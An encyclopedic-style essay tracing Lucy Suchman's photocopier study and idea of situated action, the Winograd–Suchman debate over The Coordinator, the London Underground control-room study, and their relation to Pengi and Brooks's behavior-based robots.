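# Lucy Suchman's influence on human-computer interaction, computer-supported cooperative work and situated robotics

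## The photocopier study and the idea of situated action

In 1979, the anthropologist Lucy Suchman came as a doctoral student to Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center (PARC), a laboratory famous for its part in developing the personal computer. Her best-known work began there, with people trying to use a photocopier. It led her to argue that plans do not determine human action in general, although people make and use them. She used the term *situated action* for action as people work it out moment by moment from their circumstances, whether or not they have a plan.

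Suchman first made the argument in her anthropology thesis at Berkeley, which PARC issued as a report in February 1985 and Cambridge University Press published as a book in 1987. It found readers in human-computer interaction (HCI), the field that studies and designs how people use computers, and in computer-supported cooperative work (CSCW), which studies how people work together and designs computer systems for that work. Some roboticists also began calling their machines "situated", meaning that the machine's behavior depends on continuous contact with its surroundings. It is unclear whether they took the idea from her, since the word was already in circulation. In the acknowledgements of *Plans and Situated Actions*, Suchman (1985) thanked the AI researcher Stan Rosenschein for recent conversations about "situated automata". She also thanked the computer scientist Terry Winograd, and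 the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a long-standing critic of AI, sat on her thesis committee. Szymanski and Whalen credit Work Practice and Technology, the group she started at PARC in 1989, with anchoring ethnographic methods there.

### Two accounts of purposeful action

Suchman criticized the planning model, the view common in 1980s cognitive science and AI that purposeful action consists of carrying out a plan formed beforehand. Shakey, a robot that the Stanford Research Institute developed from the mid-1960s, was an early attempt to build this model into a machine. It was designed to move itself and various objects through a set of rooms. A program called STRIPS worked backward from the goal, finding actions that would achieve it and treating their preconditions as new subgoals, until it reached the robot's present state. A second program, PLANEX, monitored the plan's execution by counting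 each step as completed, adding a margin of error for every move, and triggering a camera only when the accumulated error grew large enough. Other researchers extended the model to interactions between people, in which understanding someone meant inferring the plan behind their actions.

Her alternative came from ethnomethodology, the sociological study of the methods by which people make their actions orderly and understandable to one another. In an experiment that bears directly on the copier, Harold Garfinkel, the sociologist most closely associated with the approach, had students ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The counsellor answered at random, but the students found advice in the answers. When two answers contradicted each other, they supposed the counsellor had learned something in between or had some deeper purpose.

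Suchman drew on findings about how speakers take turns and repair misunderstandings from conversation analysis, the close study of recorded talk. When silence follows a question, for instance, people take it that the person who should answer has failed to respond. Each turn also gives speakers a chance to notice and correct a problem, which is why most misunderstandings between people do little harm.

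### A copier that customers found "too complicated"

The copier was a large machine with many features. Its advertisements showed a figure in a scientist's white coat, with the assurance that one need only press the green button. Customers disagreed. Suchman, in *Human-Machine Reconfigurations*, the 2007 edition of her book, recalled a delegation of customer service managers who traveled from Rochester, New York, to report that people found the machine "too complicated". (A popular story has it that her study gave copiers their green button. UX Magazine files this under legend, and in her own telling the button came first and the complaints second.)

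The complaint puzzled the designers, because even the most complex photocopier is a fairly simple device. Suchman spent about 20 hours in offices observing new users, who had written instructions to follow. The users were visibly confused. Suchman was confused too, so she concluded that she needed video she could replay.

Suchman persuaded her colleagues to install one of the machines at PARC and invite co-workers to try it. Henderson and Johnson (2025), in *Xerox and UI Design*, date filmed sessions of this kind to March through May 1981; people came by appointment, brought their own copying jobs and thought aloud. According to notes that Lloyd (2009), in *lucy suchman on framing technology*, took at one of her talks, the tape that became famous showed two well-known computer scientists who spent an hour and a half filling the room with paper and never produced a two-sided copy. Paul Duguid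 (2012), in *On rereading. Suchman and Situated Action*, who had PARC connections of his own, identifies one of them as Allen Newell, a founding figure of AI. If he is right, one of the two people who failed to make the copy was a man whose work with Herbert Simon Suchman cites as the seminal formulation of the planning model. Her account of the filming in the 2007 edition names nobody, but it is compatible with the story. She describes the people on the tapes as "actual scientists/engineers" and attributes their trouble to unfamiliarity with this one machine.

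Her colleagues had meanwhile started work on a remedy, an "expert help system" that would coach the user through each job. Richard Fikes designed it, and Henderson and Johnson date his work to 1981 and 1982. The thesis analyzes tapes of first-time users working with this system, so the session with Newell was probably part of an earlier round, before the system was ready.

Suchman chose tasks that had caused trouble in real offices and then left people to get on with them. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because two people sharing a task that either could do alone have to keep telling each other what they think is going on. She called the method "a sort of uncontrolled experimentation". Neither the thesis nor the 2007 account of the filming gives the number of participants, but the excerpts in the thesis come from only a handful of tapes. These are too few to show how common a given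 problem is, and she did not use them for that. In the 2007 edition, she added that the result is best read as a close study of people following instructions rather than of copier use in ordinary work.

### How the expert help system worked

The system had a video display, sensors in the copier, and a program written in LISP. It had no camera and could not understand language.

1. The user answered questions on the display. Is the original a bound document? Should the copies have images on both sides? How many copies?
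2. The answers filled in the fields of a job specification.
3. The specification selected a plan, a series of steps in which each step had its own requirements.
4. The program went to the last step of the plan and checked whether its requirements held. An unmet requirement pointed back to the earlier step that would satisfy it, and the program displayed the instructions for that step.
5. The final instruction on each display asked for something the machine could register, such as closing a cover or selecting Start. When the user did it, the check began again.

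The backward check resembles STRIPS, the subject of a 1971 paper that Fikes co-wrote. The check sometimes worked fairly well. Two users discovered partway through a job that their original was larger than standard paper, and went back to ask for a reduction. The document was still on the glass with the cover closed, so the program skipped three instructions they no longer needed and went straight to Start.

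Later the same two users had trouble because the program checked the present state of the copier but kept no history of what they had done. To make two-sided copies of a bound document, they first had to make a loose-leaf master copy. They had already done so, but the finished copies had come out with the pages in the wrong order, and they wanted to repeat the second half of the procedure. They left their job specification unchanged because they thought they were still copying a bound document, so the program sent them back to the start. They waited, and they tried opening and closing part of the machine, hoping this would register the step as done. Finally, one of them proposed changing their answer to whether the original was bound. "Not anymore," her partner agreed, and the change let them continue.

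### What the copier could not register

To compare the two sides of such encounters, Suchman arranged her transcripts in four columns. The first recorded everything the users said and did that the machine could not detect, such as reading aloud, pointing, guessing and arguing. The second recorded the few actions it could detect. The third showed the effects available to the user, chiefly the displays, and the fourth gave the design rationale for them. Person and machine interacted only through what appeared in the two middle columns. An observer could follow what the users were trying to do, largely because of the talk in the first column. The program had no access to that talk, and Suchman compared its view of the users' behavior to looking through a keyhole.

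The users filled the gap with habits from conversation, much as Garfinkel's students had done. They took a new instruction as confirmation that their last action had been right, and silence as a sign that they had left something unfinished. A repeated instruction could mean "do it again" or "you did it wrong", but on this machine it could also mean that the user had just undone an earlier step, which has no counterpart in conversation. In several sessions, users shut the entire hinged assembly for bound documents when the instruction was to slide a small cover inside it, so the program returned to the instruction for opening the assembly. One pair took this for the next step and concluded that they must have done the last one properly, though one of them remarked that she hadn't slid anything and had "just banged it down".

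Suchman gave the name "garden path" to a worse kind of trouble, in which the user makes a mistake and everything that follows seems to confirm it. Two users wanted four copies of an unbound document several pages long. Older copiers took one page at a time on the glass. This one had an automatic feeder, and the display called for all the originals at once, but nothing on the tape suggests that the users consulted it. In the four columns, the episode runs like this:

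| What the machine cannot detect | What it can detect | What the users can see | Design rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| The page is the first of several | One page goes into the feeder | An instruction to press Start | The originals are in place |
| They hunt for the button and find it on the display | They select Start | Four copies, then an instruction to remove the originals | The job is complete |
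| One user asks whether it made four of the first page | She takes page one out | An instruction to remove the copies | The feeder is empty |
| She asks whether the display says to put the next page in yet | She puts page two in | The instruction to remove the originals again | A document is in the feeder |
| She explains that she has moved the original and put in the second | Nothing further | No change | The document must come out |

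At this point the user thinks she has finished her turn and is waiting for the machine to copy page two, but the program cannot complete the old job until the feeder is empty. She even reinterprets the instruction to fit her understanding, starting to say that she has removed the original and then correcting herself to "moved". Anyone who knew the copier would have caught the error when she asked about "four of the first", but the machine's sensors could not detect the question. The display's report that the copies had been made did not reveal the error either, because it was true on both interpretations.

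Suchman granted that it is easy to imagine a designer adding a check for single sheets, and that other versions of the problem would be more or less open to testing. Her point was that an observer learns what the users intend from their talk, and a test is a substitute for that access.

In the "false alarm" the users had done nothing wrong. They wanted five two-sided copies of a bound document. An overview on the display had explained that they should copy each page once to make a loose-leaf master, then run the master through the feeder five times. After the first page, a single sheet came out, as it should, and the display moved on to the next instruction, but the users were expecting five sheets. One of them asked, "We only got one?" and, after a long pause, what they should do about it. The machine gave no answer, because its program had detected no problem. Later in the procedure they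 guessed that the machine would produce the other four by itself, waited eleven seconds, and decided that they would probably have to repeat the whole procedure five times.

### What Suchman claimed about plans

Suchman's thesis is that plans "neither determine the actual course of situated action, nor adequately reconstruct it". A plan made beforehand is necessarily vague because it has to leave room for unforeseeable circumstances. Afterward, people use the plan to account for what they did, and their account leaves out the improvising. Suchman thought the vagueness made plans useful, whereas cognitive scientists treated it as a defect to be fixed by adding detail. She compared a plan to a map. The mapmaker can leave out most of the terrain because the traveler will be able to see it, so nobody can tell from the map alone how the traveler will match it to the terrain.

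Suchman does not deny that people plan. Duguid complains that major AI theorists have repeatedly read her as offering situated action in place of planning, and she answered such readers in 2003 and 2007. The misreading has some basis in the original text, which opens by contrasting the European navigator, who charts a course and keeps to it, with the navigator from Truk in the Pacific, who has an objective and steers by wind, waves and stars as they come. A hasty reader could conclude that some people plan and others improvise. But Suchman writes in the same preface that situated action is Trukese in nature "however planned or unplanned", so the European navigator also has to respond to the conditions he meets at sea.

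The transcripts show that a correct plan, stored in the machine, was not enough for it to identify what its users were doing. But the woman with page two in her hand had something like a plan of her own, and a defender of the planning model could say that the program had ascribed the wrong one to her. Suchman's larger claim about human action relies on ethnomethodology, particularly its argument that no description can be made complete. Garfinkel once asked students to write down what the parties to a short conversation had understood by it. The task grew longer as he demanded more precision, and they gave up. Suchman held that instructions cannot be made complete either, because every added detail is one more thing that the reader must match to the object in front of her.

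Suchman argued that however good the instructions, people would still have to make sense of an unfamiliar machine for themselves, and the machine would lack the means that people use to catch each other's misunderstandings. She wrote that the designer's real project was "to engineer alternatives to interaction's situated properties". In her view, designers mistook the plan for the action, and so never investigated how well the two corresponded. She did not consider the gap between them a problem in itself.

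## The Coordinator, the control room and the uptake in HCI and CSCW

Suchman gave CSCW an argument and also helped to organize the field. Her *Curriculum Vitae* lists her as program chair of the second CSCW conference, in 1988, and of the first conference on participatory design (designing systems together with the people who will use them), in 1990. Irene Greif and Paul Cashman had coined the name CSCW in 1984, only four years before the 1988 conference, according to *Technology and social interaction* (Heath, Knoblauch and Luff, 2000).

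At the 1988 conference, John Bowers and John Churcher warned designers against message systems built on the assumption that a conversation will follow a set course. They thought designers of such systems would end up coercing users without meaning to. Five years later, Suchman applied the warning to The Coordinator, which a friend of hers had helped to design.

### One request in The Coordinator

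The friend was Terry Winograd, the Stanford computer scientist she had thanked in her thesis. He and Fernando Flores, a former Chilean finance minister who trained people in "communicative competence", had worked out the ideas behind The Coordinator, a message system for office PCs. They started from speech act theory. The philosopher J. L. Austin had pointed out that some utterances, such as "I pronounce you husband and wife", do things and are neither true nor false. John Searle later sorted speech acts into five kinds. The Coordinator relied chiefly on two of them, directives and commissives, which are roughly requests and promises.

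Winograd's *A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (1987) described how The Coordinator handled requests. Suppose Ann wants a report from Ben. She picks "Request" from a menu and gets a template with spaces for Ben's name, anyone who should receive a copy, the general subject and a short description. Under the prompt "What is your request?" she can type anything, because the program does not interpret the text. It then prompts her for the dates by which Ben should respond and finish, and for the date of an alert. She can leave all three blank.

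Ben reads the message and selects "Answer". The program has a diagram of the "conversation for action", in which circles stand for the states of the conversation and arrows for the speech acts that lead from one state to another. It uses the diagram to work out which moves are open to him. He can promise, decline, make a counter-offer, or report that he has already done the job. The menu also lets him acknowledge the message, say when he will decide, or write a free-form note, and these leave the state as it was. He chooses "Promise". The program drafts "I promise to do as you request", and he sends it unchanged. (Winograd reported that a surprising number of messages needed nothing more.)

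"Decline" now disappears from Ben's menu. He can report completion or cancel, with or without making a new promise. Once he reports completion, it is Ann's turn. If she declares herself satisfied, the conversation is complete; otherwise it returns to the state in which Ben still has a promise to keep. Until the conversation is complete, the program can list it among his promises, her requests, or the commitments due on a given day.

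The copier's help system had tried to infer what people were doing from the covers they opened and the buttons they pressed. In The Coordinator, Winograd and Flores had people declare their intentions themselves, which Winograd called a key design issue. Because this prevented much of what had gone wrong at the copier, Suchman objected to The Coordinator for a different reason.

### Hotrodders and soldiers

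Suchman (1993), in *Do Categories Have Politics?*, argued that a system of this kind carries "an agenda of discipline and control" over the people who work with it. She based her argument partly on conversation analysts' finding that a speaker's intention takes shape during the exchange, partly through the hearer's response. If Ann asks Ben whether he is busy on Thursday, his reply helps to settle whether she has made a request or only small talk. The Coordinator requires Ann to decide which it is before she sends the message.

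Winograd and Flores regarded that requirement as a benefit. They believed that people mostly work without noticing the commitments they make, and would act more effectively if they learned to label them. Suchman asked who had decided that office workers needed to learn this, and what was wrong with the elaborate ways people in organizations already have of describing and judging one another's conduct.

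Suchman drew on a 1966 lecture by Harvey Sacks, a founder of conversation analysis, to explain the politics of labels. Sacks discussed a recording of teenagers talking about which cars and clothes were most likely to get a driver picked up by the police. Adults had imposed the category "teenager" on them, but "hotrodder" was their own. Sacks called "hotrodder" a revolutionary category because the teenagers themselves decided who counted as one and what a hotrodder's car should look like, and they dealt with anyone who fell short.

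Suchman took her other example from the philosopher Michel Foucault. By his account, people in the seventeenth century recognized a soldier by his honorable bearing, but by the eighteenth, armies had come to treat the soldier's body as something they could train through exercise. Suchman suggested that The Coordinator would train intentions in the same way. The comparison is out of proportion to an office menu that includes a free-form option, and Winograd later emphasized this.

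Suchman had better support for her argument in a remark that Flores, Winograd and two colleagues had published in 1988. They wrote that they were designing mainly for places where authority and obligation were stable, and that The Coordinator had done best where users were confident of their position and power. Suchman concluded that it was a tool for reproducing an established order. The remark does show that the designers knew The Coordinator suited some social arrangements better than others.

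She had less evidence about how people actually used The Coordinator. She cited two field reports, from 1986 and 1990, in which users had taken up some parts of the system and ignored others. These reports are awkward for her argument, because discipline is weak if people can ignore it. She suggested that any success the system had might owe more to its adaptability than to the theory behind it.

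### The ledger in Winograd's reply

Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, thought Suchman had written a melodrama, with managers and computer scientists as the villains and workers as their victims. She had asked why computer scientists make up typologies, and he gave the practical answer that programs can only work with fully defined categories, much as civil engineers have to work with the materials at hand. He also denied that the diagram stopped anyone from describing a conversation in other terms, just as Rudolf Laban's notation for dance had not prevented people from studying dances in other ways. Winograd was right about this, and Suchman overstated her claim to the contrary.

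Winograd's main argument, drawn from his family's business, was that speech act categories do for commitments what bookkeeping does for money. His grandfather had started a small firm early in the twentieth century, paying for things out of his pocket and putting the customers' money back into it. This worked until the business grew and he needed records, some for himself and some for the tax authorities. Winograd argued that an organization with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers around the world needs standard procedures even more, because people who never meet have to be able to match their accounts.

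Suchman had used the ledger comparison herself, and it supports both her argument and Winograd's. Winograd mentions in passing that his grandfather became more cautious about people putting money in *their* pockets once he had an employee or two. So the records let people in different places coordinate and also let the owner check up on the staff. A log of who promised what by which date can serve both purposes too.

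Winograd conceded more than his tone suggests, agreeing that organizations should not build such representations without the people whose work they describe, and that no representation captures everything that matters to those people. He also reported that the approach had worked much better with engineering change orders in a large manufacturing division than with researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. His rule of thumb was that people welcome explicit structure where they already work with forms, and resent it where they have been getting by with ordinary email. Although he gave no figures, this was the most useful evidence either of them offered about how people used such systems.

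### Twelve commentaries and an answer

The field's journal, *Computer Supported Cooperative Work*, then gave the dispute its own section in Volume 3, Issue 1 (1994), which contains twelve commentaries. Suchman replied to them together in *Speech Acts and Voices* (1995).

Richard Harper complained that Suchman had missed the opportunity to study The Coordinator in use, which one would expect someone with her training to do. She agreed, but held that what designers write about their systems is also open to criticism. That is a fair point, but it means we can learn about the designers' aims from her paper and little about whether anyone in an office felt disciplined.

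Dave Randall pressed Suchman on whether categories have any political force of their own. She had included a footnote about missionaries who banned native names and gave people Christian ones, and Randall asked whether the new names or the ban did the damage. Suchman replied, "Both." She also admitted that she was deeply undecided about how far a tool's design shapes how people can use it. Randall also thought she had badly misread Sacks by turning his interest in ordinary talk into a theory of social control. She defended her reading by pointing out that Sacks himself had connected changes in categories with social change.

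Graham Button added to the case against speech act theory as an account of conversation. Michael Lynch made a distinction that bears more directly on Winograd's defense, between the claim that requests and promises are already implicit in all coordinated work and the claim that people would do well to organize their work around them. Winograd's reply contains both claims, though the second could be true even if the first is false. He defended his categories as practical tools, valid insofar as they were useful, but he also wrote that they are implicit in every interaction in which people coordinate their actions.

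Thomas Malone had researched message systems in which users could leave fields blank or fill them in unconventionally. In reply to his *Commentary on Suchman article and Winograd response* (1995), Suchman assured him that she did not mean to turn "manager" into a demonic category. In *Accountability and discipline* (1994), Agre, a builder of AI programs who had become a critic of the field, called for analysis of the institutions in which people use such systems. Suchman welcomed this because it suited the narrower position she was now defending. She objected to some people imposing categories on others for the others' improvement, not to categories as such. When Winograd said that the goal was effective coordination, she asked who would decide what counted as effective, given that people in the same organization often want different things.

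Winograd does not really answer that question in his paper, though his support for worker participation is a partial answer. His point about scale stands, because Suchman never explained how thousands of strangers could keep track of their commitments without shared categories. The idea of situated action does not by itself count against The Coordinator. If plans are resources that people interpret as they go, the label "promise" can be a resource too. Her case against the system also depended on her claim about who chooses the labels.

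### A control room on the London Underground

Christian Heath and Paul Luff did the kind of study that Harper had found missing from Suchman's paper, but of a different technology. They observed and interviewed staff in a London Underground control room, and made audio and video recordings of them at work. The study took place on the Bakerloo Line, according to *Collaborative Activity and Technological Design*, AcaWiki's summary of their first paper on the subject (1991). A line controller managed the gaps between trains. A divisional information assistant sat beside the controller, made announcements to passengers and watched the platforms on closed-circuit television. Both worked from a paper timetable and could see a long display with lights showing where the trains were.

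On paper their jobs were separate. In practice they coordinated closely, and mostly without telling each other anything:

- The assistant overheard the controller's calls to drivers, inferred what had gone wrong, and began the appropriate announcement without being asked.
- When controllers rewrote the timetable to cope with a disruption, they muttered the numbers aloud as they went, so that colleagues could follow the changes.
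- On one occasion a controller was on the phone and had failed to notice trouble on the line. The assistant glanced rapidly back and forth between the display and a monitor to draw the controller's attention to it. This did the job without an open correction, which would have intruded on the controller's territory.

Heath and colleagues add that staff emphasised particular words when speaking to drivers over the radio, so that others in the room would catch them. In an emergency, such as a suspect package at a station, nobody had time to brief everybody else. The shared displays helped, but staff could make sense of a glance or a mutter only because they had also followed the earlier problems that day.

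In The Coordinator, the exchange between controller and assistant would have required a request, a promise and a report of completion. A defender of speech act theory could call the muttering an implicit request, since Winograd had allowed that even silence can count as a move. But if anything can be a request, the theory explains little about how the assistant recognized this one. The study does not refute Winograd's argument about large organizations, because the controller and assistant sat side by side and he was concerned with people who cannot overhear each other.

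Heath and Luff concluded that giving each person a private screen would make it harder for colleagues to see what that person was attending to. They proposed an electronic timetable that staff could mark with a pen, as they did the paper one, with the changes going at once to everyone who needed them. Martin, in *Control Rooms*, describes studies of this kind as hallmarks of CSCW and traces the field's interest in "awareness" to them. Awareness is the knowledge of what colleagues are doing, which people in one room pick up without trying and which a system has to supply when they work apart. Martin also reports that sociologists and computer scientists at Lancaster University used a similar study of air traffic control to build prototypes, but that no new control system went into service as a result.

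The references in Heath and Luff (1992) suggest that the Underground study owed less to Suchman than its reputation as a "situated action" study implies. *Collaboration and control* cites Winograd and Flores and a 1989 paper on video that Suchman wrote with Randall Trigg, but not *Plans and Situated Actions*. Heath had already published a book on filmed medical consultations in 1986, so he did not need to learn the method from the copier tapes. He and Suchman had both learned from ethnomethodology and conversation analysis.

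The research did have institutional ties to Suchman, though. Rank Xerox's Cambridge laboratory paid for part of it, and Heath and colleagues later wrote that she had facilitated a number of workplace studies at the Xerox laboratories in Britain and the United States. They also credited her book with the "most profound impact" in bringing such studies about. Luff, Hindmarsh and Heath put a chapter by her directly after the introduction to their 2000 collection, *Workplace Studies*. This documents her influence on the growth of workplace studies as a movement, but there is less evidence that she shaped this particular study.

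### Maps and scripts

The Underground timetable fits Suchman's account of plans well. Staff treated it as the definition of good service and rewrote it whenever the trains didn't run to schedule. But most of the time people also simply follow a timetable. Kjeld Schmidt, a CSCW researcher in Denmark, thought that others in his field had forgotten this.

In *Of maps and scripts*, first presented at a conference in 1997, Schmidt (1999) argued that CSCW had taken one view of formal procedures for granted, that the evidence for this view was weaker than people believed, and that other studies contradicted it. Suchman had compared a plan to a map, and Schmidt replied that some procedures and artifacts do work like maps, while others work as scripts.

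The kanban card, common in factories, shows what a script can do. The card travels with a bin of parts, and when the bin is empty, the card goes back to the people who make those parts and authorizes them to produce a fixed number more. They do not have to know why the parts are needed or ask anyone how many to make. The card is valuable because it spares people a decision they would otherwise have to make every time, and calling it a resource for action, though true, leaves this out.

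Suchman had already granted part of this. In her answer to the commentaries she wrote that general formulations exist, are useful and have consequences for particular occasions, and that she wanted to know how people make them effective and who does so. A kanban card depends on such work, since somebody has to notice when a bin contains damaged parts or a card has gone missing. Schmidt's objection therefore does not refute her basic claim that no plan applies itself. It counts against the way many readers had used that claim, as though formal procedures were always loose guides that people improvise around. It also gives Winograd some support, because people may want a script for work such as engineering change orders, where his approach had worked well.

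In *The critical role of workplace studies in CSCW*, Schmidt also observed that nobody doubted the prominence of workplace studies, but that researchers more widely had grown skeptical about how much these studies contributed to the design of systems.

### From CSCW into HCI

HCI had a well-developed alternative to Suchman's approach. In the early 1980s Stuart Card, Thomas Moran and Allen Newell (the Newell whom Duguid places on the copier tape) had created GOMS, which models a computer user in terms of goals, available operations, methods for reaching a goal and rules for selecting among methods. Researchers typically tested such models in experiments. Heath and colleagues read Suchman as giving HCI researchers a reason to leave the laboratory and watch people use technology in their ordinary work.

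Paul Dourish, a computer scientist who had written with Button about bringing ethnomethodology into design, turned that reason into a more general theory in *Where the Action Is* (2001). He used the term "embodied interaction" for the way people create and share meaning by acting with things and with each other in the world. In philosophy, he drew mainly on phenomenologists such as Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty. From Suchman he took the argument that participants create the order in an interaction as they go along, and he concluded that designers can provide materials for people to use, but the users will decide what those materials mean.

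By 2007 this line of thought was prominent enough for Steve Harrison, Deborah Tatar and Phoebe Sengers to call it a paradigm. *The Three Paradigms of HCI* describes a first paradigm concerned with engineering a good fit between person and machine, a second that treats people and computers alike as processors of information, and a third that covers work on embodiment, on values and on meaning that depends on the situation. Suchman had criticised a version of the second in 1987. The third is much broader than her work and includes research on emotion and education that owes her little.

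HCI's main professional body, the Association for Computing Machinery's special interest group on computer-human interaction, elected her to its academy in 2002 and gave her its Lifetime Research Award in 2010. By then the book had appeared in Japanese and gone into a second edition.

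## Pengi, Brooks's robots and situated AI

In the mid-1980s two graduate students at MIT, Philip Agre and David Chapman, stopped believing in the planning model and set out to build a program that could act sensibly without making plans. *Pengi* (Agre and Chapman, 1987) describes the result, a program that plays a video game. Agre and Chapman accepted that people often make plans and follow them, but argued that underneath any planning, people are also deciding from moment to moment what to do.

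In the game Pengo, the player steers a penguin around a board scattered with ice cubes while bees chase it. A bee can kill the penguin by stinging it or by kicking a cube into it, but the penguin can kill a bee only by kicking a cube into it. A plan to sneak behind a particular cube and kick it at a particular bee usually fails, because the bee flies off or another bee kicks the cube first.

### One kick

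Chapman wrote most of Pengi. Its decisions come from several hundred logic gates, which have no memory of their own and so cannot hold a plan or a model of the board. The gates depend on a visual system based on a theory of visual routines by the vision researcher Shimon Ullman. According to Ullman, people see how things are arranged by combining simple operations, such as picking out an object, marking it, and checking whether the space between two marks is clear.

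Agre's doctoral thesis, *The Dynamic Structure of Everyday Life* (1988), traces a single attack through Pengi's circuitry. One marker stays on the penguin throughout the game, and a second stays on the bee that currently matters most. A third hops among moving objects near the penguin, and when it lands on a bee closer than the current one, the second marker moves to that bee. A fourth hops among the nearby cubes. The circuitry accepts a cube as a projectile if the path from the cube to the bee is clear, the cube is not already sliding, and the bee is not about to reach it before the penguin does. The penguin then moves until it is level with the cube, runs up to it and kicks it.

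Pengi does not store the steps of this attack as a list, though they look like a plan when written down. The circuitry keeps rechecking the conditions, so the attack stops if the bee flies out of range. If a more dangerous bee appears, the second marker moves to it and the penguin deals with that one.

Agre and Chapman used *deictic representation*, which identifies a thing by its current role for the agent. A conventional program would name the bees BEE-34 and BEE-35 and keep a model of where each one was. In Pengi, whichever bee is under the second marker is the-bee-I-am-chasing. Phrases like this were labels for the designers' own use and do not appear in the program. Because the gates respond to the role, the same wiring works for every bee in the game.

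Agre thought that people represent much of their surroundings this way. Someone who knows what to do when the-cup-I-am-drinking-from is empty can apply that knowledge to any cup. The scheme also accounts for mistakes in which a person gives one object two roles without connecting them. At an outdoor café, Agre once put his coffee mug on his newspaper to hold it down in the wind. When he later picked up the mug to take a sip, the newspaper blew away.

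Agre's impression was that Pengi played a little better than he did, which meant that it won from time to time. Chapman was an expert, and some of his tactics were too subtle for the two of them to describe. Pengi also did silly things in situations they had not wired it for. Its job was easier than a human player's in one respect, because it received a list of the objects on the screen and did not have to find them in an image. Still, Pengi showed that behavior can look planned when no plan is producing it. This matters for Suchman's argument because the planning model treats orderly behavior as a sign of a plan.

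It was unclear whether wiring of this kind could handle more than a game. Matthew Ginsberg had criticized "universal plans", a proposal for working out in advance what to do in every possible situation, and he extended the criticism to Pengi. Chapman replied in *Penguins Can Make Cake*. One defense, given in Spector's course notes *Situated Activity*, is that a program that uses roles instead of names does not have to work through all the combinations of individual bees and cubes. But Agre suspected that even for a single video game, an expert's ways of directing attention were more complex than he and Chapman could comfortably wire by hand.

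### Directions to the subway

Pengi makes no plans, but its designers still saw a use for them. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) objected to one view of how people use plans. On this view, a plan is a program that a clever planner writes and a simple mechanism called the executive carries out. The executive returns control to the planner if something goes wrong.

They thought that writing such plans would take an impractical amount of computation in any realistic world. The executive would also cope badly with surprises, including welcome ones. On a trip to the kitchen for a pen, it might detect a closed door, but it would probably walk past a pen on a desk outside the kitchen. It would also have to match the plan to the world. An instruction to put block A on block B assumes that the executive can tell which block is A. This is easy if every object has a bar code, but it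 takes work with luggage at an airport.

Agre and Chapman preferred to think of a plan as communication that its user has to interpret. Their example was a set of directions from Agre's flat in Boston to the subway, about three blocks away. The directions were to turn left out of the door, go down to the end of the street, cross Essex, go left up the hill and take the first right. Three people who did not know the area tried them, and all three reached the subway.

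The directions leave out nearly everything. Essex Street had no sign near that corner, which bothered the walkers but did not stop them. They had to take a short detour around a fence to reach the hill. "The hill" was enough because they could see only one from where they stood. They also had to know not to count a driveway as the first right, and to keep off the street if it was full of slush.

Suchman had said much the same about the copier's instructions. Agre and Chapman added that people also have to interpret their own plans in this way, and suggested that the ability to plan grows out of talking with others during shared activities. They presented this as a hypothesis, and evidence from three walkers on one short route cannot establish such a general claim.

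Agre and Chapman also videotaped pairs of people playing cooperative arcade games. One player would shout "Turn left!", and the other might first turn right, kill a monster that would have shot her in the back, and only then turn left. The player who had shouted did not treat this as disobedience. Pengi could not have followed such an instruction. Agre and Chapman thought that a harder version of Pengo might require Pengi to consult a plan, perhaps in something like natural language, but they had only begun to work on this. Their account of how plans work therefore depends on what they saw people do, since the program demonstrates only improvisation.

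### Robots in layers

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist in the same laboratory, wanted to test ideas about intelligence on machines with real sensors. In the usual design, a robot sensed its surroundings, updated a model of the world, made a plan and acted. Brooks wrote in *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991) that one pass through this cycle often took one to five minutes, or longer. Shakey had worked this way only because its rooms were bare and carefully lit, with dark baseboards that made the edges of the floor easy to find.

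Brooks divided the control system by behavior instead. In an early robot called Allen, the bottom layer, *avoid*, used sonar to keep the robot away from walls and people. Above it, a *wander* layer set a new heading now and then, and an *explore* layer chose somewhere to go. Each layer connected sensing to action by itself, and higher layers overrode particular signals in the layers below. *Explore* needed no instructions about obstacles because *avoid* kept running and steered around them. Brooks named this design the subsumption architecture. He tested the robot before adding each new layer and loosely compared the process to evolution.

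The layers have no central model of the world. They consist of small processing units that send each other simple numbers, and a fixed order of priority settles conflicts between them. Brooks argued that a robot cannot get a complete model of its surroundings from its sensors, and that it can act competently without one. It can often also do without a stored sequence of steps, because an action changes something in the world and sensing that change triggers the next action.

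Work of this kind became known as behavior-based robotics. Genghis, a six-legged robot 35 centimeters long, walked over rough ground using 57 of these units, without calculating a path for its body. A robot arm built by Jonathan Connell could find and pick up a soda can in cluttered surroundings. Maja Matarić's robot Toto found its way around an office by landmarks, so the approach did not rule out representation. But each landmark was part of the network that steered Toto, not an entry in a separate map for a planner to consult.

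Brooks admitted that in twenty years nobody had demonstrated a mobile robot that could do everything Shakey did, but in a more ordinary environment. Critics called the new approach unprincipled and doubted that it would scale up. He replied that traditional systems relied on descriptions supplied by people and would never transfer to the places where his robots already worked. Neither side had results that could settle the matter, because researchers in the field mostly built demonstrations and seldom ran controlled experiments. Some had already begun to compromise by putting a conventional planner on top of a behavior-based system that dealt with the world in real time.

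### Who took what from whom

Agre and Chapman credited Suchman with introducing them to ethnomethodology, and cited her book when they called their own subject "situated activity". In his thesis, Agre thanked her for showing him "the intellectual cultures within which I first believed what I heard myself saying".

Agre had begun voicing doubts about planning before he met Suchman and Dreyfus. In his autobiographical essay *Toward a Critical Technical Practice* (1997), he recalled spending a couple of years writing down small episodes from his daily life, such as silverware that kept sliding into the garbage disposal while he washed the dishes. The exercise convinced him that AI had started in the wrong place, but hardly anyone could follow his explanations. He sought out Suchman and Dreyfus to find words for what he had noticed. They got him reading Garfinkel and Heidegger, whom he found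 impenetrable until he stopped treating their books as specifications for a mechanism. Chapman wrote that he was one of several researchers who had realized independently in 1985 that activity does not require plans. Suchman seems to have given the two men a vocabulary and a sociological tradition rather than their first doubts about planning.

The link to Brooks is weaker. He listed sociology among the inspirations for the new robotics, but his 1991 article does not cite Suchman. It does cite "What Are Plans For?", which cites her, and Brooks had commented on drafts of that paper and of Agre's thesis, so he had probably encountered her ideas secondhand. But his work looks like a parallel development. He dated the new approach to about 1984, when a number of people began rethinking the problem "somewhat independently", and nothing in the design of his layers suggests her influence.

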